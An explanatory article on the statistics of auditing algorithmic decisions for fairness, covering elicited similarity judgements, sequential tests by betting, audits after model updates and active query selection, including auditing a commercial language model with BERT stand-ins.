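The students had no personal stake in the tool, and Jung and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration. It shows that people can answer such questions and that a model can be trained on the answers. Because the researchers measured error and fairness on the training data, they didn't test whether 50 pairs per person are enough to make the model accurate and fair for new defendants.

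### Similarity is cheap to learn, tolerance is expensive

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) has respondents judge separately whether two people should be treated similarly and whether a given difference between their scores is acceptable. An auditor's objection combines these two questions. The lender already has scores for a fixed pool of n people and wants to meet the new standard while minimizing the largest change to anyone's score.

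In Shah's main example, the scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and neighbours differ alternately in one of two features, such as income and type of employment. The community protects either the pairs that differ in income or those that differ in employment. All the income pairs differ by the same amount, so answers about one of them apply to all. Respondents sometimes make mistakes, so the lender has to repeat its questions. With the error model that Shah fits to real respondents, the lender needs at most 382 answers to identify the protected pairs with 95 percent probability, whether the pool has 20 people or 20,000.

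The lender can then give both members of each protected pair the same score, without asking about tolerance. If the true tolerance is at most half the step between neighbours, the largest change to anyone's score is at most twice what is necessary.

Getting within 10 percent of that minimum takes far more questions. Suppose the share of respondents who accept a difference drops from 73 to 27 percent as the difference grows by 0.05. With a 5 percent chance of failure, any method then needs an average of at least 480 answers about tolerance for a pool of 20 people and 52,000 for a pool of 200. The number grows as n² because a larger pool has smaller steps between neighbours, and therefore a smaller tolerance, while respondents are no more precise.

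Shah proves these results only for a lender who knows in advance which pairs will get the same answers. Finding such classes of pairs among real applicants could take many more questions, and Shah leaves that problem open.

The accompanying studies with COMPAS data tested the questions but not the query counts. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Another 60 people each judged whether the difference in risk scores within each of 200 similar pairs was acceptable. Black respondents accepted 42 percent of the differences and white respondents 50 percent. Respondents judged only defendants of their own race, so the gap in acceptance rates could come from the respondents or from the cases.

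Shah then trained models with the median tolerances from this study, 0.039 and 0.063. Compared with a tolerance of 0.10, the share of similar pairs with too large a difference fell from 22 to 3 percent, and accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 percent. (The models used somewhat different features from those the respondents had judged, so the results don't show how well the models met the respondents' own standard.)

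Shrinking all scores towards one half removed every observed violation without changing any yes-or-no decisions at a cutoff of one half. A lender that asks people about scores and then applies a cutoff could therefore produce scores consistent with their answers and still approve one of two similar applicants while refusing the other.

### A known distance doesn't make learning fast

A lender that knows the distance perfectly still has to find out whom to approve. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, the learner is given the distance and sees only the result of the action it chose. It has to learn the boundary where approving and refusing are equally good.

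Without a fairness constraint, the learner only has to determine which side of the boundary an applicant is on. Under the constraint, approval probabilities must change gradually near the boundary, and the best way to spread that change depends on how many applicants are close to each part of the boundary. The learner therefore has to estimate a whole function along the boundary, which causes the added regret mentioned earlier. That regret is of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) and outgrows √T.

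With four features, reducing the added regret per round to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds, and with ten features it takes a billion times as many. For one common way of measuring distance, no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The constraint is stricter than the one in the work on auditors, because it applies to all possible applicants, not just those in the same batch. Asking about similarity can't eliminate the need for these extra rounds, since the answers contain no information about who will repay.

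### When asking first is cheaper

The table compares the auditors' work over 10,000 rounds, assuming ten seconds per judgement and omitting constants. It also leaves out the few numerical questions, and comparing three or four applicants may well take longer than ten seconds.

| Method | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor in every round | 1.9 million | 5,300 |
| Ilvento, 3 reference applicants | 35,000 | 97 |
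| Ilvento, 156 reference applicants | 2.7 million | 7,500 |
| Ilvento, 156 reference applicants, "too close to call" allowed | 670,000 | 1,900 |
| Jung and colleagues, as in their study | 2,150 | 6 |

With three reference applicants, the questions take as much work as auditing 184 rounds, so asking them first saves work after about eight days of hourly batches. With 156 reference applicants, they take as much work as auditing 14,200 rounds, which is more than the entire run. Asking first therefore takes much less work if the auditors' standard is simple, but may take more if it isn't.

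Asking first also protects applicants starting in the first round, whereas a learner that relies on audits has to make mistakes to learn. But nobody sees the errors that remain in the learned distance. Suppose the distance is too large for 1 percent of pairs, and the policy treats those pairs as differently as the distance allows. Then at least 9.6 percent of batches contain a violation, by the same calculation as for random pairs earlier. A learner optimized for accuracy will tend to use whatever gaps the distance allows, so such errors are likely to cause violations.

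A change in the population can make this much worse. Suppose the original sample contained no one who works through delivery apps, and such workers later make up 10 percent of applicants. About 88 percent of batches then include at least one of them. No auditor has considered applicants of this kind, so the lender's estimates for them are guesses. An auditor who looks at every round would report the first unfair gap, and the bounds for learning from audits hold for any sequence of applicants.

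The auditors' views can change too. Ilvento assumes that they stay the same while the lender is asking, and suggests replacing older auditors' distances with newer ones if opinions shift gradually. But the lender first has to notice the shift. If an auditor who once put the employee and the self-employed applicant 0.38 apart now puts them only 0.10 apart, a lender that hasn't noticed will keep treating such pairs with a gap of 0.40.

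Meeting several possible standards at once can require much larger score changes than meeting any one of them. In an example by Shah with five people, meeting either of two standards requires changing scores by at most 0.1, but meeting both requires a change of 0.4. In the worst case, the change is n − 1 times as large for a pool of n people, or 19 times for 20 people. This factor can't exceed 9 if every tolerance is at least 0.1.

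A lender with a simple standard could instead repeat its questions every month. With three reference applicants, this would take about 1,400 hours over the fourteen months, roughly a quarter of the time needed to audit every round. A change in the auditors' views could then go unnoticed for up to 720 rounds.

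## Testing a running system and knowing when to stop

An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a researcher, only has to decide whether the lender's policy is fair, not train it. She usually looks at group fairness, for example the gap between two groups' approval rates. She can measure that gap by counting approvals, without a panel to judge which applicants are similar. Each query is then a single decision, and she has to work out how many decisions she needs to rule out chance.

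### The cost of a fixed sample

Suppose the auditor draws n decisions at random from each group and calculates the two approval rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a rate based on n independent decisions is off by t or more is at most

2·exp(−2nt²).

An auditor can estimate the gap to within 0.1 by estimating each group's rate to within 0.05. For 95 percent confidence overall, each of the two estimates can have a 2.5 percent chance of being off by more than that. Solving 2·exp(−2n × 0.05²) = 0.025 gives n = ln(80)/0.005, or about 880 decisions per group. Estimating the gap to within 0.05 takes about 3,500 per group.

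These figures are cautious because they allow for both rates being off by the full amount in opposite directions, which rarely happens. If the auditor applies the same inequality directly to the difference between the rates, she needs about 370 and 1,480 decisions per group. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 190 and 770.

If one group makes up 10 percent of the lender's applicants, a batch of 20 contains two of its members on average. Collecting 880 decisions about that group takes 440 rounds, or 18 days of hourly batches, and collecting 3,500 takes more than ten weeks.

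### Why half the gap takes four times the sample

In all three calculations, halving the margin quadruples the required sample, because chance errors in an average shrink only with the square root of the number of decisions. If a fair lender approves half of each group, a sample of 50 decisions per group typically shows a gap of about 0.1 by chance. With 200 per group, the typical gap is about 0.05. To detect a real gap Δ, the auditor has to get the typical chance gap well below Δ, so the sample has to grow as 1/Δ².

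Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that any test that flags a fair system at most 5 percent of the time, and is certain to flag an unfair one eventually, needs at least ln(20)/K observations on average to flag an unfair system. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation provides on average against the best-fitting fair explanation.

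Each observation is a pair of decisions, one from each group. With approval rates of 55 and 45 percent, K is about 0.01, and any such test needs at least 299 pairs on average. With rates of 52.5 and 47.5 percent, it needs about 1,200. Near 50 percent approval, K is almost exactly Δ². If the test also has to work for any gap, however small, the required number of pairs grows slightly faster, by a factor that depends on the logarithm of a logarithm.

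The relationship between the gap and the required sample size is different at the extremes. If the lender approves everyone in one group and 90 percent of the other, the minimum is only 42 pairs, and with 95 percent it is 85. Halving the gap only doubles the sample because every refusal falls in the same group.

### When every check is clean

Random checks that find no individual violations can't prove that a policy is perfectly fair, but they can limit how common violations are likely to be. If a share v of all cases are violations, the probability that n random checks find none is (1 − v)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about n = 3/v. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, an auditor can exclude a violation rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Excluding a rate above 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes 3,000 clean checks.

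The choice between checking whole rounds and checking separate pairs matters here too. If 300 rounds are all clean, at most 1 percent of rounds are bad, but one auditor has to make 57,000 comparisons to check them. Checking 300 separate pairs takes only 300 comparisons, but even if all are clean, there could still be 1.9 violations per batch on average, enough for every round to be bad. To guarantee at most 1 percent bad rounds from separate pairs, the auditor would have to rule out a violation rate above one in 19,000, which takes 57,000 clean pairs, as many comparisons as checking the 300 rounds.

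A good system can easily fail such a test. If 0.5 percent of rounds are bad, a random sample of 300 rounds will be entirely clean only 22 percent of the time. An auditor who wants to allow one bad round has to decide this beforehand and check about 475 rounds instead of 300.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

These calculations assume that the auditor fixes the sample size, tests once and stops, but someone monitoring a running system will want to test again as new decisions come in. Suppose she tests the lender every month on fresh data, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. Over fourteen months, the chance that a perfectly fair lender fails at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent. If she instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the chance rises more slowly but still approaches 100 percent as she keeps testing.

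She can correct for this by making each test stricter than the last, for instance by allowing a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm on the first test, 1.25 percent on the second, and so on. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5 percent, but the tenth test allows only about a 1 in 20,000 chance, so it will miss many real gaps.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a method that stays valid however often the auditor looks. They adapted it from a more general test by Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the lender favours one group:

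1. She chooses a stake, before seeing the next decisions.
2. She observes one decision from group A and one from group B, and records 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.
3. She multiplies her wealth by 1 + stake × (A's result − B's result).
4. If her wealth has reached 20, she stops and declares the lender unfair. Otherwise she continues with the next pair.

With a constant stake of 0.2 on group A, the first six pairs might look like this:

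| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | refused | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | approved | approved | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | approved | refused | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | refused | approved | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | refused | refused | 1 | 1.15 |
| 6 | approved | refused | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the approval rates are 55 and 45 percent, the auditor wins about 30 of every 100 pairs and loses about 20. Her wealth is typically 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰ = 2.7 after 100 pairs, 7.5 after 200 and 20.5 after 300. She stops at about the 300th pair, almost exactly the minimum number that Agrawal and colleagues prove any test needs.

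If the lender is fair, winning and losing are equally likely, so the auditor's expected wealth stays at 1. The chance that her wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, she could stop whenever she reached 20 and end up with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, but no stopping rule yields an average profit in a fair game. The bound covers all her checks together, so she may check after every pair, stop early, or continue beyond the planned end because the result looks promising.

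If her budget runs out first, she may end the test with a lottery. With a wealth of 7.5, she may declare the lender unfair with probability 7.5/20, or 37.5 percent, and the total risk of a false alarm still doesn't exceed 5 percent. She may do this only once and can't resume the test afterwards.

The stake is hard to choose. With a stake of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same 30 wins and 20 losses would reduce her wealth to 0.18, even though she is right about the lender. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the stake after each pair with a standard learning method called Online Newton Step, which also determines the group to bet on. They prove that the average number of pairs needed grows as 1/Δ² times a logarithm. With the constants from their proof, a gap of 0.1 could take about 103,000 pairs, so the theorem doesn't help much in planning an audit.

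If a regulator tolerates a small gap, the auditor splits her wealth between two bets, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts the tolerance from her winnings at every step. The number of pairs she needs then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a gap of 0.1 takes roughly four times as many pairs to detect as it would with no tolerance.

Low wealth doesn't show that the lender is fair, because the gap may be small or the auditor may have looked at too few decisions. To certify compliance, she would have to bet against the opposite claim, that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

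Chugg and colleagues compared a betting test with a standard permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance can produce. They used credit-default records, where the model's average predictions for the two groups differed by 0.034, and US census data, where they differed by 0.09. To measure false alarms, they created a fair model by raising the disadvantaged group's predictions until the averages matched. When they repeated the permutation test on each new batch without correcting for the repetition, it sometimes detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, but only at settings where it also flagged the fair model as unfair more than half the time. With the correction, it was usually slower than the betting test. The betting test kept false alarms below the chosen level throughout.

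### Sequential audits in practice

The June 2026 study by Pitsiorlas and colleagues shows how many queries such an audit might take when the auditor sees only a model's yes-or-no decisions. Unlike betting, their test can also end with a finding of compliance. After each query, it compares the best-fitting explanation with a gap above the tolerance to the best-fitting one with a gap within it. The auditor finds a violation when the first fits the data 16 times better, and compliance when the second fits 4.75 times better. These thresholds come with no exact error guarantee.

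The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. One dataset, ACS, contains Californian census records from 2018, and the other, Adult, is an older benchmark for the same task. For each dataset, Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one neural network properly and another for only one pass over the data. They set the tolerance at 0.05 and the maximum at 4,000 queries, and audited each model 20 times with the test cases in random order. The true gap is the gap across all the test cases.

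| Measure | Data and model | True gap | Average queries | Correct | No verdict | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Adult, full training | 0.172 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Statistical parity | Adult, one pass | 0.171 | 215 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Statistical parity | ACS, full training | 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Statistical parity | ACS, one pass | 0.089 | 2,412 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
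| Equal opportunity | ACS, full training | 0.020 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity | ACS, one pass | 0.009 | 1,257 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Equal opportunity | Adult, full training | 0.075 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity | Adult, one pass | 0.082 | 2,492 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The statistical parity results roughly follow the 1/gap² law. With full training, the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.122 on Adult and by 0.042 on ACS, a ratio of 2.9. The law therefore predicts about eight times as many queries for ACS. The audits took twelve times as many, even though the cap cut some of them short.

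Almost all the failures on equal opportunity were audits that ended without a verdict. Both Adult models violated the standard, but by only about 0.03, and the auditor could use only the 3,362 people who actually earned more than $50,000. The remaining failures were 2 runs out of 20 in which the auditor found a violation in a compliant model. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the error rate exceeds the intended 5 percent.

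An auditor who used the full budget every time was right in 95 to 100 percent of runs, but this comparison is biased in her favor. On the Adult dataset, her equal-opportunity sample included all 3,362 eligible people, and the true gap is defined by those same people, so she could hardly be wrong. She also always gave a verdict, while the study counts inconclusive sequential audits as mistakes.

Access to the model's internal scores before they become probabilities cut the average for parity on ACS from 2,349 queries to 708. It didn't help with equal opportunity, where most audits based on these scores ended without a verdict. They also measure a gap in scores instead of decisions, and a model can have one without the other. (An auditor may also save queries by choosing informative cases instead of random ones.)

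An audit's outcome can depend on which fairness measure the auditor picks. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to satisfy statistical parity. Its parity gap was 0.004, but its equal-opportunity gap was 0.323.

### How long a verdict stays valid

All these tests assess the system that produced the data. If the lender's learner changes the policy after every round, a sample that takes 440 rounds to collect comes from 440 policies, and its average may not describe any of them. A lender that favoured men in the first half of the sample and women in the second can look fair on average. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of fairness in running systems, therefore distinguishes fairness measured by past outcomes, by the system's average bias and by its current bias.

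Betting remains valid when the policy or the applicants change, as long as "fair" means that the gap is zero in every round. The auditor will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but she may miss one that soon closes. She may also be slow to detect a gap that opens late, since the proof by Chugg and colleagues allows a delay as long as the fair period before it.

An auditor who mainly wants to detect changes can use a test that keeps checking whether one began recently. Such a test will eventually raise a false alarm, so she can only choose the average time until that happens. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that the delay in detecting a real change is then at least about ln(γ)/K, where γ is the average time to a false alarm and K is again the evidence per observation. The bound is exact only in the limit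 of very rare false alarms. With one false alarm per 10,000 pairs and a new gap of 0.1 near 50 percent approval, it gives about 920 pairs. For a group that makes up 10 percent of applicants, that is 460 rounds, or 19 days, of unfair treatment before an auditor can reliably detect it.

Many organisations buy access to a model from a provider, so they don't control when their system changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The study made 248,400 calls over 13 months. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same access route. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

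The preference persisted across all models and dates, so the first audit was right about the direction of the bias but not its later size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Facchini concludes that a change of model should trigger a new audit, whereas yearly audit duties set audits by date.

Keeping the old model does not solve the problem either, because the population changes. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed models that predict complications after surgery, using more than 1.7 million cases from US veterans' hospitals over eleven years. Gaps between groups shifted in both the original and the regularly updated models. Updating sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gaps.

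### Comparing a model with its replacement

To find out whether an update reduced a gap, an auditor can run the old and new models on the same cases. To compare their errors, she also needs the true outcomes, which may be expensive to obtain. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) obtains outcomes only for cases on which the models disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference in their error rates doesn't depend on the outcome. If the models disagree on 3 percent of 10,000 cases, 300 outcomes are enough to compare their errors on this sample. The method also divides the permitted risk of error among successive updates, so one guarantee covers the whole series.

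This saving doesn't fully carry over to fairness gaps. Ceross and Zhu (2026) point out in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that disagreements show how much each group's rate changed but not how large the gap was before or after. If women's approval rate rises by 5 points, the gap may shrink or grow, depending on which group was ahead.

Estimates of a gap's size are also biased upward, because chance differences in either direction count as positive gaps. In an example by Ceross and Zhu, the old model treats two groups identically and the new one has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model shows an average gap of 2 points by chance, while the estimate for the new model is close to 5. The measured increase is therefore only 3 points on average, when the true increase is 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more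 stable but does not remove the bias.

They then simulated 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 cases per period. A change counted only if it exceeded 0.5 percentage points. With one common way of calculating the margin of error, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, 3 reached a wrong one and the rest were inconclusive. Another common method gave equally wide margins from the same data, but 376 audits reached a correct conclusion and 43 a wrong one. The share of conclusions that were wrong rose from 4 to 10 percent. In 13 of the 43, the auditor concluded that there had been a reduction when there hadn't. A procedure that reaches more conclusions is therefore not necessarily more reliable.

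### Auditing updates in advance

An auditor could try to approve a range of updates before the owner makes them. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, January 2026) shows when this is possible for statistical parity. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions and knows the class of models the owner may switch to. In weak auditing, she has to find one model in that class whose parity gap is as close as possible to the current model's. In strong auditing, she has to find all models in the class with nearly the same gap, so the owner can pick any of them.

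If the class is finite, both are possible. For weak auditing, the number of decisions she needs is of the order of

(18/ε²) · ln(8N/δ),

where N is the number of models in the class, ε the permitted error in the gap and δ the probability of failure. With 1,000 models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 21,600 decisions. For a million models, it is 34,000. The sample grows slowly because the auditor can evaluate every model on the same people.

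For infinite classes, the requirement depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension. It measures how many ways the models can treat members of the two groups, counting patterns that are equivalent for parity only once. For example, straight-line cutoffs on two features can sort three people into approved and refused in eight ways, but only five differ for parity. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of this count, here about 2.3.

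Weak auditing is possible only if the SP dimension is finite, and the sample it needs grows in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε². The constants are again large, and even for straight-line cutoffs the upper bound is about 540,000 decisions for an error of 0.1 and groups of equal size. If the class of models is flexible enough to sort arbitrarily many people in every possible way, neither weak nor strong auditing is possible. Real models usually avoid this problem in theory because they have a limited number of adjustable parameters, but auditing a large neural network may still require an impractically large sample.

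Experiments with COMPAS and student-performance data suggest that smaller samples can work. Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with a neural network or a collection of decision trees, and tested a finite selection of possible replacements. With 1,000 samples, the average error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data. Both averages are within a tolerance of 0.05 but exceed the 0.005 that they had set.

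The lender's auditor could use the same idea without predicting any updates, if she is allowed to run each new policy on a secret file of applicant profiles. By Hoeffding's inequality, she needs about 2,700 profiles per group to estimate the gap within 0.1 for all 10,000 policies at once, only three times as many as for one policy. This works only if nothing about the file influences the policies. If the lender adjusts its policy after each verdict, the verdicts gradually reveal what is in the file, and the policies may become fair to those profiles but not to real applicants. The auditor also has to replace the profiles when the population changes.

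## Choosing which decisions to inspect

An auditor who samples decisions at random uses many queries on cases whose outcomes she could have predicted. If she knows what kind of model the lender uses, she can pick the cases that most narrow her estimate of the approval gap.

### Two queries instead of 740

Research on this idea began with *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), in which an auditor wants to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates to within ε. She knows the make-up of the population and a class of models that includes the lender's, and she may submit any applicant profile.

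Suppose the lender scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and approves everyone at or above a cutoff that the auditor doesn't know. Men's scores are spread evenly between 20 and 100, and women's between 0 and 80. With a cutoff of 0, the lender approves everyone and there is no gap in approval rates. As the cutoff rises to 20, the gap grows to 25 percentage points. It stays there until the cutoff reaches 80 and then shrinks back to zero. To know the gap to within 10 percentage points, the auditor needs to test only two profiles, one with a score of 10 and one with a score of 90.

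| Lender's decisions | Cutoff | Possible gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves both | 10 or lower | 0 to 12.5 points | 6.25 |
| refuses 10, approves 90 | between 10 and 90 | 12.5 to 25 points | 18.75 |
| refuses both | above 90 | 0 to 12.5 points | 6.25 |

The estimate is at most 6.25 points off. With random sampling, she would need about 370 decisions per group, or 740 in total. In the middle row she still has almost no idea where the cutoff is, but she doesn't need to know.

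The general method works the same way:

1. The auditor starts with all the models in the class.
2. She works out the largest and the smallest gap among the models that remain. If they differ by at most 2ε, she stops and reports the midpoint.
3. Otherwise she submits another profile, discards every model that would have decided differently, and returns to step 2.

To choose the best profile in step 3, she plans for the least helpful answer. Let V be the set of remaining models and V(x, y) the part of it that gives answer y for profile x. The number of queries she still needs in the worst case is

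Cost(V) is 0 if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε. Otherwise, it is 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V(x, y)).

Auditing the lender with a cutoff takes two queries. Yan and Zhang prove that no method without random choices can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer.

### An estimate that survives a change of model

The stopping rule makes the estimate valid for every model that fits the answers, not just the one in use. If the lender in the example moves its cutoff from 30 to 70, its decisions on the two profiles stay the same and so does the estimate. The auditor can confirm this by submitting both profiles again. If the lender changed its cutoff after every round, she would need two automatic queries per round, or 20,000 over 10,000 rounds, but no panel. This works only while the scores and the population don't change.

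A random sample does not provide this assurance. Yan and Zhang show this with a class of models that includes every way of deciding about the members of one group, while the lender refuses everyone in the other. Suppose the first group has 1,000 members and the lender refuses them all. About 180 random queries are enough to estimate the group's approval rate to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence. But a model that refuses those 180 people and approves the other 820 would give the same answers and have a gap of 82 points between the groups. To rule out all such models, the auditor has to query at least 800 of the 1,000 people.

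The same example shows that choosing cases at random can save queries when the auditor only wants to estimate the current gap. If she picks cases by a fixed rule, there is always a model that behaves differently on everyone she leaves out, so the number of queries she needs grows with the size of the group. With random sampling, that number doesn't depend on the group's size.

### How the number of queries grows

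For a class of N models, Yan and Zhang prove two upper bounds on the cost. Without constants, they are

(1/ε²) · ln N and θ · ln N · ln(1/ε).

As the required accuracy rises, the first bound grows as quickly as the number of audits random sampling needs. The second bound can be far lower, depending on the disagreement coefficient θ, which is small if models that agree on most people can differ only on a small part of the population. For single cutoffs, θ is 2. With 1,000 models and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 690 and the second is about 32. With ε = 0.01, they are about 69,000 and 64.

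Finding the best profile to submit may take an impractical amount of computing, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster algorithm. It guesses a model and looks for a small set of profiles that would settle the gap if the guess were right about all of them. If the guess is wrong about any, the algorithm guesses again, which happens at most ten times with 1,000 models. But its guarantee is much weaker. With 10,000 possible profiles and a 5 percent chance of failure, the guarantee allows roughly 1,100 times the lowest possible number of queries, so it doesn't ensure any saving over random sampling. In Yan and Zhang's experiments, the algorithm still narrowed the range of possible gaps more than random sampling did with the same number of queries.

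The auditor can use a more direct method on linear models if each group's features follow a bell curve. A linear model adds up weighted features and approves applicants whose total is high enough. The auditor changes one feature at a time and uses a binary search to find the value at which the decision flips. For ten features, if she runs the search once per group, the paper's formula gives about 420 queries for an accuracy of 10 points and 530 for 1 point. Random sampling would take 740 and 74,000 queries, respectively.

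But some of these profiles are more than 6,000 standard deviations from the average applicant. A real lender's system would probably reject them as errors, and even if it didn't, its decisions about them might have little to do with how it treats real people.

### Auditing a language model with two stand-ins

An auditor can't list all the models that a large language model might be, so in *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train small models to stand in for the large one. They measure fairness by how well a model ranks cases within each group. For a model that detects hate speech, this is the probability that it gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. If that probability is 0.90 for comments about white people and 0.76 for comments about Black people, the gap between the groups is 0.14.

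The auditor first submits a small random sample and records the scores. She then trains two copies of BERT, a small language model, to approximately reproduce those scores, one with the largest gap it can have and the other with the smallest. She estimates the gap as the midpoint between the two. Next she submits the cases on which the two copies disagree most, with extra weight for groups that are underrepresented so far, and trains both copies again with the new scores.

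Hartmann and colleagues tested this on about 50,000 online comments and 50,000 short biographies. For the comments, they built a biased model with a gap of about 0.14. For the biographies, they had OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini guess people's occupations, and compared men with women. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to first fall below the target. Stratified sampling draws cases at random but keeps the groups in proportion, and power sampling more often picks cases with scores near the middle of the scale.

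| Method | Comments, error 0.02 | Comments, error 0.05 | Biographies, error 0.02 | Biographies, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins, chosen cases | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Stand-ins, stratified sample | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Stratified sampling alone | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Power sampling | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

The headline result is a 41-fold reduction in queries, from 5,956 to 144. Most of this comes from the stand-ins, which alone reduce the number to 457, a factor of 13, because they let the auditor draw conclusions about comments she never submitted. Choosing which comments to submit reduces it by another factor of three. For the biographies, choosing cases removes only a third of the queries that remain after using the stand-ins.

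The looser target is uninformative for the biographies because the true gaps there were between 0.02 and 0.045. An auditor who reported a gap of zero without submitting anything would have been within 0.05.

A real auditor also can't see her own error, so she has to decide when to stop from the distance between the two stand-ins' gaps. For the comments, the true gap was between those two gaps in 95 percent of checks. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was between them in only 33 percent, although it usually lay just outside, by 0.01 on average. BERT is too different from the commercial model to imitate it well, so Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. They also acknowledge that repeatedly training the stand-ins takes a lot of computing power, which is a problem for the small organisations they want to help.

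### Several groups at once

With four groups, there are six pairwise gaps, and an auditor may want to know the largest. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes a query that covers all groups together. The auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the company reports only how the decisions compare. For a man and a woman, the company reports that he did better, she did better, or both got the same decision. If the decisions were the same, the auditor doesn't find out whether both applicants were approved or both were refused.

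The auditor can still estimate the gap between men and women, because it equals the share of random man-woman pairs in which the man does better minus the share in which the woman does. The company reveals less about its model than if it disclosed every decision. The auditor keeps a set of rules that could describe the comparisons, draws applicants at random, and submits them only if the remaining rules disagree about the answer.

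The number of queries the auditor needs depends on two properties of those rules. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension measures how many comparisons can vary independently. The star number is the size of the largest set of cases in which each case has its own rule that differs from a common reference rule on that case and no other in the set. If the reference rule is correct, the auditor can rule out the other rules only one at a time, by querying the case where each one differs.

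Under Ajarra and Basu's lower bound, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as both the dimension and the smaller of the star number and 1/ε, where ε is the share of comparisons the auditor may get wrong. If ε is 5 percent, her estimate of any gap can be off by up to 10 percentage points.

In the upper bound, the star number determines how many of the sets she draws the auditor can avoid submitting. Suppose the dimension and the star number are both 20, the chance of failure is 5 percent, and constants are omitted. For ε = 0.05, she draws about 490 sets of applicants and submits about 150. If she halves ε, she draws 980 but submits only 170. If the star number is infinite, the bound allows for submitting every set she draws.

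Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, German credit records and student data. With 1,000 queries, its errors were generally much smaller than those of random sampling within each group. They were also smaller than those of a method that reconstructs the whole model, except when that method found exactly the right model among its candidates. Ajarra and Basu divided the German data into four groups, so 1,000 queries there involve 4,000 decisions by the company. They also compared their method with Yan and Zhang's for two groups and a linear model. On COMPAS, the errors were 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference that wouldn't matter to a regulator who tolerates a gap of 0.05.

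### When choosing cases saves nothing

All the large savings depend on knowing something about the model. Yan and Zhang prove that this dependence is unavoidable for flexible classes of models. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of people that models in the class can sort into approved and refused in every possible way. If the VC dimension is much larger than 1/ε², there are populations and models for which any auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, about as many as random sampling needs, however she picks them.

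For an accuracy of 2.5 points, 1/ε² is 1,600. Large neural networks are usually far more flexible than that. An auditor who knows only that the lender uses such a network therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a random sample, although she may save queries in practice, as Hartmann and colleagues did. If her accuracy target is loose, she also has fewer queries to save, because a random sample already needs few.

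Assuming a simple class of models doesn't help the auditor if the company's model is outside that class. Suppose the lender in the first example secretly uses a higher cutoff for women. The auditor's two profiles would then be far too few, and she could not tell this from the answers. A random sample would reveal the larger gap, because it requires no assumption about the model. All these guarantees also require the company to answer the auditor's queries with the same model it uses for real applicants.

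### Audits as a threat

Audits can also deter violations if a company or person expects to lose more from an audit than they could gain by breaking the rules. The number of audits needed then depends on the size of the penalty and can be very small.

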